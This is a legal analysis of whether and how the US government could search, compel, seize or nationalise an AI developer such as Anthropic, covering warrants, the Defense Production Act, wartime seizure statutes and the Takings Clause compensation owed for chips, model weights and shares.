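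The company waited three years for that money, and the risk of liability had not deterred the raid. In *Guest v Leis* (2001), a federal appeals court weakened the Act's protection for shared computers by holding that police are not liable under it for taking protected material that is mixed with evidence on a suspect's machine. The Act would probably not protect a developer's secret model weights, since the developer has no plan to publish them. It is more likely to help an author whose drafts are stored on the developer's servers.

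Customers of Megaupload, a file-storage company based in Hong Kong, lost much more. In January 2012, American prosecutors charged the company and its founder, Kim Dotcom, with large-scale copyright infringement. The government seized its web addresses and had its money frozen. The 1,103 servers that Megaupload rented from Carpathia Hosting in Virginia held about 25 million gigabytes of files, including pirated films and music as well as people's own photographs and documents.

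Agents searched the servers under a warrant, copied what they wanted and left the machines in place. Within days, prosecutors told the court that they had finished and that the hosting companies could start deleting data. Megaupload could no longer pay its bills. Carpathia, one of the hosting companies, said keeping the servers cost it $9,000 a day, but it did not wipe them. Customers could not reach their files. In the Netherlands, another hosting company, LeaseWeb, erased 630 Megaupload servers in early 2013.

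One customer, Kyle Goodwin, filmed high-school sports in Ohio for a living. He had stored his videos on Megaupload, and his own hard drive had failed shortly before the raid. With lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, he asked the court to return his files under Rule 41(g). Prosecutors replied that the government did not have the files, since the servers were still at Carpathia, and that his complaint was with the companies. In October 2012 the judge said he would hold a hearing on the facts. By 2017 the judge had still not decided, and Goodwin's lawyers were asking an appeals court to make him do so.

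The government took the company's money sooner. It won a civil forfeiture case by default in 2015, because the court would not hear Dotcom and the other defendants while they stayed abroad to avoid the criminal charges. An appeals court upheld the result in 2016.

Copying the disks would have spared Jackson's business most of its losses, but it did not help Goodwin, who lost his files because the government had cut off the company that gave him access to them. If prosecutors froze an AI developer's accounts, its customers could be in the same position, even if agents removed no servers.

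### Why these powers do not let the state run a model

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model on terms the company had refused. Refusing to sell something is not a crime, so officials would have had no offence to describe in a sworn statement, and a judge could not have issued a warrant. If officials suspected an unrelated offence, a warrant would let them search for evidence of it. They could copy model weights if these were relevant, for example in a case about stolen trade secrets, but they would have no authority to use the copy for military purposes.

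Courts have come close to deciding how far investigators may reuse the files they copy. In 2003, army investigators copied the hard drives of Stavros Ganias, an accountant, while looking into one of his clients. They kept his unrelated files, and more than two years later tax investigators got a new warrant to search those files for evidence against Ganias himself. An appeals panel ruled in 2014 that keeping the files for so long had violated the Fourth Amendment. In 2016 the full court restored his conviction because the agents had acted in good faith, and it left the constitutional question open. Even in that case, the government wanted the files as evidence and had a judge's permission to search them.

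Forfeiture goes further, because the government becomes the owner. Federal agencies may keep forfeited property for official use, so smuggled servers could end up in a government data centre. In 1990 the federal government took over a large share of the Bicycle Club, a Californian card casino built partly with drug money, and held it for years while the casino stayed open. To take over an AI developer this way, prosecutors would have to tie the company itself to a serious crime, and the forfeiture would have to be proportionate to it. They would also have to keep the company's engineers working during litigation that could last years.

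Criminal powers are more useful to a government as a threat than as a way to take servers. American courts rarely ask why investigators chose a target if they had probable cause, and a large company that handles exports, copyrighted data and customers' messages can be investigated on many grounds. Steve Jackson Games was never a suspect, but it went without most of its seized property for almost four months. A developer that expected the same treatment might agree to terms that the government could not impose by warrant.

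## Which American laws would authorise taking over an AI company?

A president who wants to run a private company's model needs authority other than a search warrant. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's claim that his office gave him enough authority to take over private industry in an emergency.

### The steel mills and the Iranian assets

In late 1951 the United Steelworkers and the big steel companies failed to agree on a new contract, and the union later called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and almost every weapon they used contained steel. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Little changed inside them. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to run the mills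 for the government, and the companies could still pay dividends. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again 12 days later, but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a district judge ordered Sawyer to stop, and an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, began hearing it on 12 May and ruled against Truman by six to three on 2 June. The government had held the mills for 55 days, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days.

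In the Court's opinion, which FindLaw (2024) reproduces, Justice Hugo Black started from the rule that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorised the seizure, and it admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two laws that allowed it to take property. It called the procedure in one of them, the DPA, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". It relied instead on the president's general executive power and his command of the armed forces. Black answered that keeping factories open during a labour dispute was a job for lawmakers, not the military. Congress could have authorised the seizure, but in 1947 it had rejected an amendment allowing the government to seize businesses in labour emergencies.

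Lawyers now rely more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. The president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authority, and Jackson wrote that a seizure under a statute would have "the strongest of presumptions" behind it. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. His power is weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group, because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with shortages and strikes. As attorney general in 1941, he had defended President Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft factory, but in the steel case he refused to treat it as a precedent.

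The Court allowed the president more power in *Dames & Moore v Regan* (1981). In November 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage, President Carter used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign threats, to freeze Iranian government property in the United States. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, said Iran's atomic energy agency owed it about $3.4 million, and it persuaded a court to hold Iranian bank assets as security. To free the hostages, Carter agreed in January 1981 to cancel such court orders, send the assets back and move American companies' claims to an international tribunal.

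The Supreme Court upheld the deal eight days after hearing the case. It held that IEEPA authorised the transfer of the assets. It found no statute that authorised suspending the lawsuits, but presidents had long settled claims against foreign governments, and Congress knew this and had not objected, which the Court treated as consent. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that cases fall along a spectrum rather than neatly into Jackson's three categories, and he stressed that the ruling was narrow.

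*Dames & Moore* would give a president little support for seizing an American AI developer. The frozen property in that case belonged to a foreign state, the companies kept a way to pursue their claims, and presidents have no comparable history of taking over software companies without objection from Congress. The case would be more useful to a president who had made an agreement with another country. If the United States and China agreed to halt large training runs, for example, the president could argue that a stop order carried out an international settlement. A president who wanted a model for the army would be in a position closer to Truman's when he seized the steel mills.

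### What the Defense Production Act covers

American officials mention the Defense Production Act (DPA) more often than any other statute when they want to compel an AI company. Congress modelled it on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942 and passed it in September 1950, a little over two months after the Korean War began. Most of the government's case against an unwilling developer would rest on one subsection in Title I, which contains three powers.

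The government routinely uses the first power, which lets the president require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. Rozenshtein notes that the government buys software and IT services this way. The president can also make a company accept a contract if he finds that the company can perform it. The last power lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate.

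Officials used the allocation power during the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. They have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a law professor at Syracuse University and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Baker describes its wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Because officials have used it so little, judges have had few chances to rule on its limits.

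The Act's definition of "facilities" easily covers data centres, since it includes most buildings other than farms, churches and homes, along with services related to their use. Allocation orders, as the Commerce Department's regulations describe them, leave the owner in charge of the building. They can require a company to reserve capacity for defence orders, require it to take or avoid a particular action, or limit how much of a resource one programme may use.

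Title VII contains a separate power to demand information. Officials can issue subpoenas, require reports and inspect premises as needed to administer the Act. Biden's reporting rules relied on this part of the Act. An inspector could learn a great deal about how a developer works, but the power to inspect does not include a right to run the developer's model.

Commerce Department regulations let companies refuse some orders. A supplier may normally reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. It may also refuse to hand over something it makes only for its own use and has never sold, which could protect a model that a developer runs internally but has not released. However, the department can override these exceptions, and wilfully disobeying a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

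The Act once went further, because Title II let the government requisition property, a power Ackerman wants to restore. Neenan and Nicastro (2023) explain in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* that Congress let four of the original seven titles lapse in 1953, including Title II, which expired on 30 June. Congress formally repealed the four titles in 2009. The requisition procedure that Truman's lawyers had found too slow therefore no longer exists, and the DPA gives the government no general power to take possession of a company's property.

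### Four demands on Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. The contract it had already signed with Anthropic banned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to accept the new terms and threatened to use the DPA if he did not. Other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work too.

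Hegseth did not say which part of the Act he would use. Rozenshtein assumes he meant Title I, and argues that its reach depends on what the government demands.

The government ordinarily uses the Act to move its orders to the front of the queue, and Anthropic would have almost no grounds to refuse such an order. But faster service on the same terms would not have settled the dispute.

**Claude without the contractual limits.** The government would say that it wanted an existing product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulation on regular terms of sale supports Anthropic, as does the Pentagon's earlier agreement to these terms. But the government could instead rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Charlie Bullock,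 a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, says neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government. Anthropic's position would be much weaker if it had ever supplied Claude to another customer without the same limits.

**A retrained model.** Federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have claimed that the Defense Production Act lets them make companies accept contracts for things they do not normally produce. Baker finds no such power in the text and argues that if Congress had wanted to grant it, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of services covers the development of critical technology, which might include retraining. It could also point to March 2020, when Trump used the Act to make General Motors accept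 a contract for ventilators, which it did not normally make. But General Motors was already preparing to build them, so no judge had to decide whether the order was lawful.

The government would still have a better case than the FBI had against Apple. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that helps courts carry out their existing powers, while Congress wrote the DPA to let presidents compel companies. But a judge might doubt that a power over production includes making a company change how its product behaves.

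**Possession of the servers.** The government would have its weakest case here. In 1950 Congress put allocation in one title and requisition in another, which suggests that it did not think the power to allocate facilities included the power to take them. The requisition title has since expired. A president who took a data centre would be doing something that Congress once allowed, under conditions, and then stopped allowing. His lawyers could reply that Congress let an emergency power expire as a war ended, which is different from forbidding seizures. That argument might move him from Jackson's weakest position into the zone of twilight, but he would still have no statute authorising the seizure.

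The government could still get much of the benefit of a seizure through allocation. Officials could order a cloud company to reserve all its AI servers for defence work, while the company continued to own, power and repair them. A court might decide that a broad enough order amounted to requisition, so an order for a tenth of the servers would be much easier to defend than an order for all of them.

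If Hegseth had issued a formal order, Bullock expected Anthropic to obey under protest, because refusal could be a crime, and to ask a court immediately for a temporary block, which judges can sometimes grant within days. Anthropic kept its two limits despite the threat, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk instead of ordering it to supply Claude. That designation was hard to reconcile with the DPA threat, because it treated Claude as too risky to use, while the threat implied that the armed forces could not do without it.

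### Other laws that allow possession or control

Several older laws go further than the DPA in some respects. None of them mentions AI, and each has a condition that an ordinary contract dispute would be unlikely to meet.

| Law | Condition for using it | What the president can do | Most recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | A company fails to fill a compulsory military order | Take and run the company's plant or other facility | Compulsory orders in the 1991 Gulf War; plant seizures under an earlier version in World War II |
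| Title 10 industrial mobilisation power | War, or imminent war, and a refused order | Take and run a plant that makes military supplies or could readily do so | Compulsory orders in 1991; the army seized Smith & Wesson's factory under an earlier version in 1918 |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed war or threat of war for wired networks; any national emergency for radio | Close communications facilities or put them under government control | World War II; a 1951 order on shutting down radio stations during air raids |
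| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Freeze or regulate property in which a foreigner has an interest | Used constantly for sanctions; used to confiscate Iraqi state money in 2003 |

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, the military draft law, is the closest thing the president has to a power to seize an AI company. The government must first place an order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces. If the company refuses to fill it, or will not sell at a reasonable price, the president can take immediate possession of its plant and run it. The section does not require a declared war, but Congress must have authorised the purchase exclusively for the armed forces, and general spending on commercial AI might not qualify.

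A developer would also argue that a model is not an "article". In 2015 a federal appeals court held, under a different law, that digital files sent over the internet are not "articles" because they are not material things. The government would reply that servers are material things. But the Act lets it take the facilities of the company that refused the order, and Anthropic rents most of its servers. If Anthropic refused an order, the president could not easily use section 18 to seize a data centre owned by Google or Amazon.

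Courts have disagreed before about what counts as a plant. In December 1944 Roosevelt sent the army to take over stores and warehouses of Montgomery Ward, a retailer that had defied a wartime labour board. He relied on an earlier version of this power, which covered facilities used for production. A district judge ruled that retailing was not production. An appeals court reversed that ruling in June 1945, and the case ended after the war without a decision from the Supreme Court. A data centre looks more like a factory than a department store does, so a wartime judge might well accept it as a plant.

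The power in Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, covers products that a company is "capable of" making as well as those it usually makes, which would help a government that wanted a new version of a model. But the power applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent. The law also refers to plants that manufacture arms or supplies, which raises the same doubts about whether it covers software.

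Both laws have served as a substitute for the DPA, which lapsed in October 1990 and was not renewed by Congress until the following August. On 8 January 1991, nine days before the air war against Iraq began, President George H. W. Bush used section 18 and the Title 10 power to keep placing priority orders for military supplies, but he did not seize any factories.

Section 706 would be more useful for stopping a model than for using one. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the president could close a data centre's network links or put them under military control, and customers would lose access to the model. The Act covers equipment and services incidental to sending messages by wire, which clearly includes a router, but it is much less clear that it includes a chip used to calculate the model's answers. Nothing in the section would give the government a copy of the weights.

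IEEPA has the broadest wording of these laws. It lets the president "direct and compel" the use of property in which any foreigner has an interest, which could arguably include the property of a large developer with foreign shareholders. The president would also have to identify a threat that came largely from abroad, and a company's refusal to sell to the Pentagon is not such a threat. Even then, he can take permanent ownership only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreigners who were involved. The Act also protects the exchange of information. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that protection when they blocked Trump's attempt to use IEEPA against the video app TikTok. A developer could make a similar argument, since a language model's main product is text.

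### The tariff judgment and major questions

IEEPA became harder to interpret broadly on 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth met Amodei. In *Learning Resources v Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act did not let Trump impose tariffs. He had relied on its power to "regulate" imports, but the majority held that this did not include a power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

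The case also divided the justices over the major questions doctrine. Under this rule, officials who claim a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it, and vague or old wording is not enough. The Court used it in 2022 to limit climate regulation and in 2023 to stop President Biden from cancelling about $430 billion of student debt. Rozenshtein expects the doctrine to make judges sceptical of ambitious uses of the DPA, especially uses that move away from priority access to existing products.

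It is uncertain how much the major questions doctrine would help an AI company. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on it in the tariff case, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. He had earlier suggested an exception for national security too, and a president taking over an AI developer would certainly cite national security.

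The size of the demand would also matter. An order that changed the terms of one Pentagon contract might be too small to raise a major question, but a claim that a 1950 law on industrial production lets the president run the whole AI industry obviously would raise one. But Congress plainly meant the DPA, unlike IEEPA, to let presidents give orders to American companies, which helps the government. Anthropic would probably do better to argue that the DPA has no requisition power and that the DPA's regulations let suppliers refuse. Those arguments could win over judges who dislike the major questions doctrine.

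### The Act's expiry and the proposed reform

Most of the DPA will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. After the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, then used the annual defence law to extend it until 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of a draft stopgap spending bill, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), replaced the September date with 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

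The Title I powers that Hegseth threatened to use are not permanent, unlike a few other parts of the Act, such as the government's power to review foreign takeovers of American companies. If those powers lapsed, the president would have to rely on the Selective Service Act and Title 10, as Bush did in 1991, and those laws fit AI less well.

The House has a longer-term proposal, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), which would extend the DPA until 30 September 2031. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it with members of both parties on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August. In the House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee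 Print 119–33* (2026), Davidson proposed adding the reform to the annual defence bill.

The reform would narrow the president's discretion. Title I now covers whatever he considers "necessary or appropriate" for national defence, and the bill would delete "or appropriate". It would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts this condition in a subsection about controlling the general distribution of materials in the civilian market, though the Congressional Research Service reads it as a possible limit on Title I as a whole. An order to one developer to supply one model to the Pentagon might not count as that kind of control, so a court could decide that it needed no declared emergency. Even if it did need one, presidents can declare national emergencies themselves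 and often do.

Other changes would make it harder for the government to gain control of a company by buying shares. It could not use the Act to acquire shares if that would bring its total holding to 15% or more. It could invest only after a finding that the company could not raise money privately on reasonable terms, and it would have to sell as soon as commercially feasible.

The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a frontier developer. More importantly, it would let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. The rules that let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not sell, or insist on its usual terms, are regulations, so officials could try to waive them if frontier models count as a critical technology. Those rules gave Anthropic some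 of its best arguments in February.

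## What would the American government have to pay?

Even if a valid statute authorized the president to seize the property, the government would still owe the owner money. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause seldom stops the government from taking property, but it entitles the owner to just compensation when property is taken "for public use".

### Payment comes after the taking

The words "public use" limit the government very little. In *Monsanto*, the government's use of Monsanto's data mainly benefited other pesticide makers. The U.S. Supreme Court still found a public use, because Congress wanted more competition and less duplicate research, and the Court deferred to that judgement. Supplying the army with a model would easily qualify. Even giving one developer's weights to its competitors might qualify, although Justice Clarence Thomas has argued for a stricter reading that would require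 the government to use the property itself or give the public a legal right to use it.

Just compensation normally means what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. According to Justia's *Just Compensation*, a guide to the case law, courts measure the owner's loss and ignore the government's gain. The payment for a seized model would therefore not rise because the model proved valuable to the military. The government also does not have to pay for value it created itself.

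An owner seeking compensation sues under the Tucker Act in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, where a judge sets the amount without a jury. The government can pay long after it takes the property, provided the award makes up for the delay. Because owners can bring this suit, the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that judges should not block a taking that the law authorises.

The government might not have to pay for a seizure that officials had no power to make. When the Supreme Court stopped Truman from holding the steel mills, it noted doubts about whether owners could recover money for such a seizure. A developer would start by arguing that no statute authorised the seizure, since winning would let it keep its property. The government's lawyers would reply that the seizure was lawful and only the amount of compensation was in dispute. If the developer won its ruling too late to save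 the property, it might struggle to get compensation because the seizure was unlawful. A federal appeals court reduced this risk in *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v United States* (1998), which lets owners recover money when officials acted within their normal duties but misread the law.

### Chips taken for 90 days

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) leaves little doubt that the government must pay for chips it seizes. Under a Depression-era programme to keep raisin prices steady, Californian growers had to give the government part of their crop (47% in 2002–03). When the Horne family refused, officials fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the government must pay for movable property just as it must for land. The growers had a right to any profit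 left over when the government sold the raisins, but that did not change the result.

One way to carry out Senator Sanders's plan would be a law that made AI companies hand over half their shares for nothing. That would be a lot like the raisin programme, and the law's defenders would have to persuade a court that it was a tax, because courts do not normally treat taxes as takings.

If the government took 100,000 AI chips for 90 days and then returned them, it would owe the owner rent for that period. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, the bill would be $432 million (100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days × $2). Each extra 50 cents an hour would add $108 million. Buying the chips would cost far more, about $3.9 billion, assuming eight chips to a server and $312,500 a server, the value Taiwanese prosecutors used in their smuggling case.

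The hourly rate is debatable. Cloud prices usually include electricity, cooling and technical staff, so the government would ask for a discount if it supplied those itself. The owner would ask for more than the usual rate because it had to clear its work off the machines at short notice. The owner could cite *United States v General Motors* (1945), in which the army took part of a warehouse for about a year and the company had to strip out its storage bins. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the price should reflect what a long-term tenant would charge to move out temporarily, including reasonable removal costs. A developer could probably claim the cost of moving its data and restarting a training run, but not the value of finishing its next model before its competitors.

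The government's own demand might also have pushed up the market rate. During World War II, the price of tugboats rose sharply because the armed forces needed so many. In 1949 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government did not have to pay that increase on a tug it had taken. If officials requisitioned chips during a shortage that their own orders had caused, they would argue for the earlier, lower rate.

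Who receives the $432 million depends on the developer's contracts. Suppose a developer leases the chips for several years at $1.50 an hour. A lease is property, so the government would pay the developer the $432 million, and the developer would keep paying the chips' owner $324 million in rent. But many developers buy computing as a service and have no lease on particular machines. In that case, the government would pay the cloud company and would probably owe the developer nothing for its broken contract.

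### Why customers get nothing for broken contracts

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923) explains why a company can recover so little from the government when a seizure ends its contract. In 1917 Omnia held a contract to buy a large quantity of steel plate below the market price. Before the first delivery, the government requisitioned the steel company's entire output for 1918 and told it not to supply Omnia. Omnia put its loss at $990,000. The Court agreed that the contract was property but held that the government had taken only the steel and had ended the contract without taking it, so it owed Omnia nothing. The Court reasoned that if the government had to pay for every contract that a wartime requisition made impossible, the number of claims would be "appalling".

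A hospital that relied on Claude would have no claim against the government if the army took the servers. It might not have one against Anthropic either, because the law generally excuses a seller whose goods the government has requisitioned, and the Defense Production Act protects companies from damages when they obey an order under it.

The government can lose this protection if it takes over the contract. In *Brooks-Scanlon v United States* (1924), it requisitioned a half-built ship and took the benefit of the buyer's earlier payments and low negotiated price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken over the buyer's rights under the contract and had to pay for them. So if officials wanted Anthropic's cheap long-term deal with a cloud company, and made the company honour it for the Pentagon, they would owe Anthropic the value of the deal. They would not owe Anthropic this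 if they requisitioned the machines directly and paid the cloud company the market rate.

### Running a business for a few years

The army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, on 22 November 1942, one day after the government asked a court for permission. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who owned the business stayed on as manager. The army used the plant to wash soldiers' clothes for more than three years, while the laundry's regular customers went elsewhere. A jury awarded the family $70,000 a year in rent, plus $45,776.03 for unusual damage to the machinery, but nothing for the lost customers.

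The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the family could also claim compensation for losing its customers. An owner whose building the government buys outright can usually move the business and keep its customers. The Kimballs could not sensibly open a second laundry while waiting to get the first one back, so the army had in effect taken their customers too. The dissenters objected that the army had no use for those customers and never served them.

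A developer would have a similar claim if the government ran it for two years and closed its commercial service. The developer would have to show what a buyer would have paid for its customers, and the Court wanted solid evidence because such value is easy to exaggerate. Past profits are one measure, but the Court accepted that even a business losing money can have valuable customers. AI customers can switch between models quickly, which would lower their value. A developer with many long-term contracts would have better evidence than one whose customers pay by the month.

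The government may also have to cover losses at a business it runs. In May 1943 it seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. The Pewee Coal Company's mine lost $36,128.96 before the government returned it in October. A lower court awarded the company $2,241.26, the part of the loss caused by government decisions, mainly to pay the miners more.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that award in 1951, but the five justices in the majority disagreed about why. Four thought that a government that takes over a business must bear its losses like any other proprietor. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the government should pay only for losses it caused. He warned that the broader rule would be disastrous for businesses that had lost money for years. The difference could be huge for a frontier developer. If a company had been losing $1 billion a month and lost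 $1.3 billion a month under government control, the government would owe $1.3 billion a month under the broader rule but only $300 million under Reed's.

### The price of a copy of the weights

The owner of model weights can claim compensation for them under *Monsanto* only if they qualify as a trade secret. LawAI describes a trade secret as information that gives a company an advantage because the company has kept it from competitors. Weights fit that description well if the developer guards them. Selling the model's answers does not reveal the weights, although competitors can use those answers to train a cheaper imitation.

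xAI tried such a claim in December 2025 against a California law that makes developers describe their training data, as Musser explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026). A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general descriptions threatened any secret, and xAI appealed. A demand for the weights themselves would not have that weakness.

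The test a court would apply to such a demand is unsettled. In *Philip Morris v Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. Musser points out that the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroys the whole property and is automatically a taking. The other weighed the financial harm, the companies' reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Keeping a copy on a military network would not destroy the secret, so the developer would have to win under the second approach or persuade a court that copying a secret for the army's own use is as direct an appropriation as taking raisins.

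The developer should have a good chance of winning compensation, but it might not get much money. Its loss from a secure military copy is roughly the fee it would have charged for one. Developers rarely sell copies of their best weights, so there is no market price. A court could look at what the Pentagon had been paying for access, what the developer charges other large customers and how soon a newer model would replace this one. It would exclude "speculative schemes", so a founder's hope that the model would lead to superintelligence would not increase the award.

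Congress might also avoid paying by requiring developers to hand over a copy of the weights as a condition of a licence, as it did with pesticide makers' data from 1978. In *Horne*, the U.S. Supreme Court found no such bargain with raisin growers, because it treated selling raisins as an ordinary use of one's own property, not a benefit granted by the government. "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," Chief Justice Roberts wrote. A developer that has publicly warned that AI could kill everyone would find it awkward to argue that its product is not dangerous. Even so, the condition must relate to the purpose of the licence. A safety regulator that wanted the weights for testing would have a much better case than one that meant to pass them to the army.

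### Patents, copyrights and section 1498

The government can already use patented inventions without permission. Under section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code, the owner cannot stop the use but can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The section also protects contractors who use the invention for the government with the government's consent, and has similar rules for copyright. If officials had a copy of a developer's software, they could run it, or have another AI company run it for them, and settle the price afterwards.

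Section 1498 also covers new plant varieties and the layouts of computer chips, but it does not mention trade secrets. A developer whose weights the government copied would therefore need to bring a takings claim. The section would not help officials get the weights either. They can build a patented invention by reading the published patent, but they would need another law to make a developer hand over a secret file.

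Trade secrets may have stronger constitutional protection than patents. In a 2025 paper, Dolbow calls the position of patents under the Takings Clause "surprisingly unsettled" and notes that the federal appeals court that hears most patent cases has repeatedly rejected takings claims by patent owners. Patent owners can still seek compensation under section 1498, but Congress could narrow that section with an ordinary law. It could not do the same to the protection for trade secrets recognized in *Monsanto*, which rests on the Constitution.

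### Shutting a model down can be free

In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close to free their workers and equipment for the war effort. The owners sued for compensation and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), because the government had never occupied or used the mines. The owner of an AI model would face the same problem if the government ordered it to stop running the model. *TakeTok* describes the takings claim that TikTok made against the 2024 law requiring its Chinese parent to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in December 2024.

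A developer could still argue that it is owed compensation because a permanent ban left its model worthless. The Supreme Court accepts that argument for land, but it has said that owners of other property should expect that a new regulation might make their property worthless. The government might therefore owe full market rent if it temporarily took a tenth of a company's chips, but nothing if it permanently banned the company's only product.

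The government can also owe nothing for property it destroys in wartime. On 31 December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army blew up the oil terminals of Caltex and two other companies to keep them out of enemy hands. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the army had used but not for the terminals. In *United States v Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held by seven to two that it owed nothing for them. Under this rule, the government would not have to pay if soldiers wiped a data centre to stop an invading army from capturing the weights. Officials might try to extend the rule to an out-of-control model by citing the old rule that a city can pull down a house to stop a fire without paying the owner. They would need to show an immediate danger, since a general fear of AI would be much closer to an ordinary reason for regulation.

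### What Anthropic would cost

A government that wanted the whole company would have to buy out its shareholders. Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026. They closed 17% higher that day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below the offer price within a week, Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December they were trading about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

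| Date of taking | Price per share | Value of all shares |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, at the offer price | $83 | about $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, at the close | about $97 | about $1.75 trillion |
| The low point within a week | below $83 | under $1.5 trillion |
| 4 December | about $120 | about $2.2 trillion |

The amount the government would have to pay rose by roughly $700 billion in about two weeks. A government that could choose the date of the taking would have a strong reason to wait for a bad week on the stock market, and the rule that sets the price on that date would generally allow it to.

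The government could also lower a company's share price by threatening to seize it. jhallard expects a developer's value to fall as soon as investors fear a seizure. Suppose officials threatened to seize Anthropic when its shares stood at $120, then took the company after the price had dropped to $83. Shareholders would argue that the government must not profit from its own threat. Courts already ignore a rise in price caused by speculation about what the government will pay, and it would be fair to ignore a fall caused by the threat of seizure too. In 1970 Congress told federal agencies to ignore such falls when they buy land for public projects, but that law does not cover shares.

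Shareholders would also have to prove how much of the fall came from the threat. If they could attribute half of it to the threat, the price would be about $1.8 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion. This would be hard to prove because the shares had recently moved just as far when nobody was trying to seize the company. Shareholders could compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies on the days when officials spoke.

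The stock-market value may be too low, because someone who buys a whole company usually pays more per share than the market price. A premium of 30% on the December figure would raise the bill to about $2.8 trillion. The special stock that lets a trust elect most of Anthropic's directors has no market price. After the purchase, the government would own a company that still had to pay its leases and other debts.

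### Whether cost alone prevents nationalisation

The federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. Anthropic at its December price would cost nearly a third of that, and it is only one of several frontier developers. In 2008, during a financial crisis, the House of Representatives voted down the first version of a $700 billion bank rescue, although it approved a revised version days later.

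Still, the government would own something valuable in return. It sold the stakes it took in banks and carmakers during the 2008 financial crisis, and it profited from the stock warrants it received for rescuing Chrysler in 1980. If Anthropic kept its value, the lasting cost would be mostly interest on the borrowing. If jhallard is right that researchers and customers would leave, taxpayers could lose most of what they had paid.

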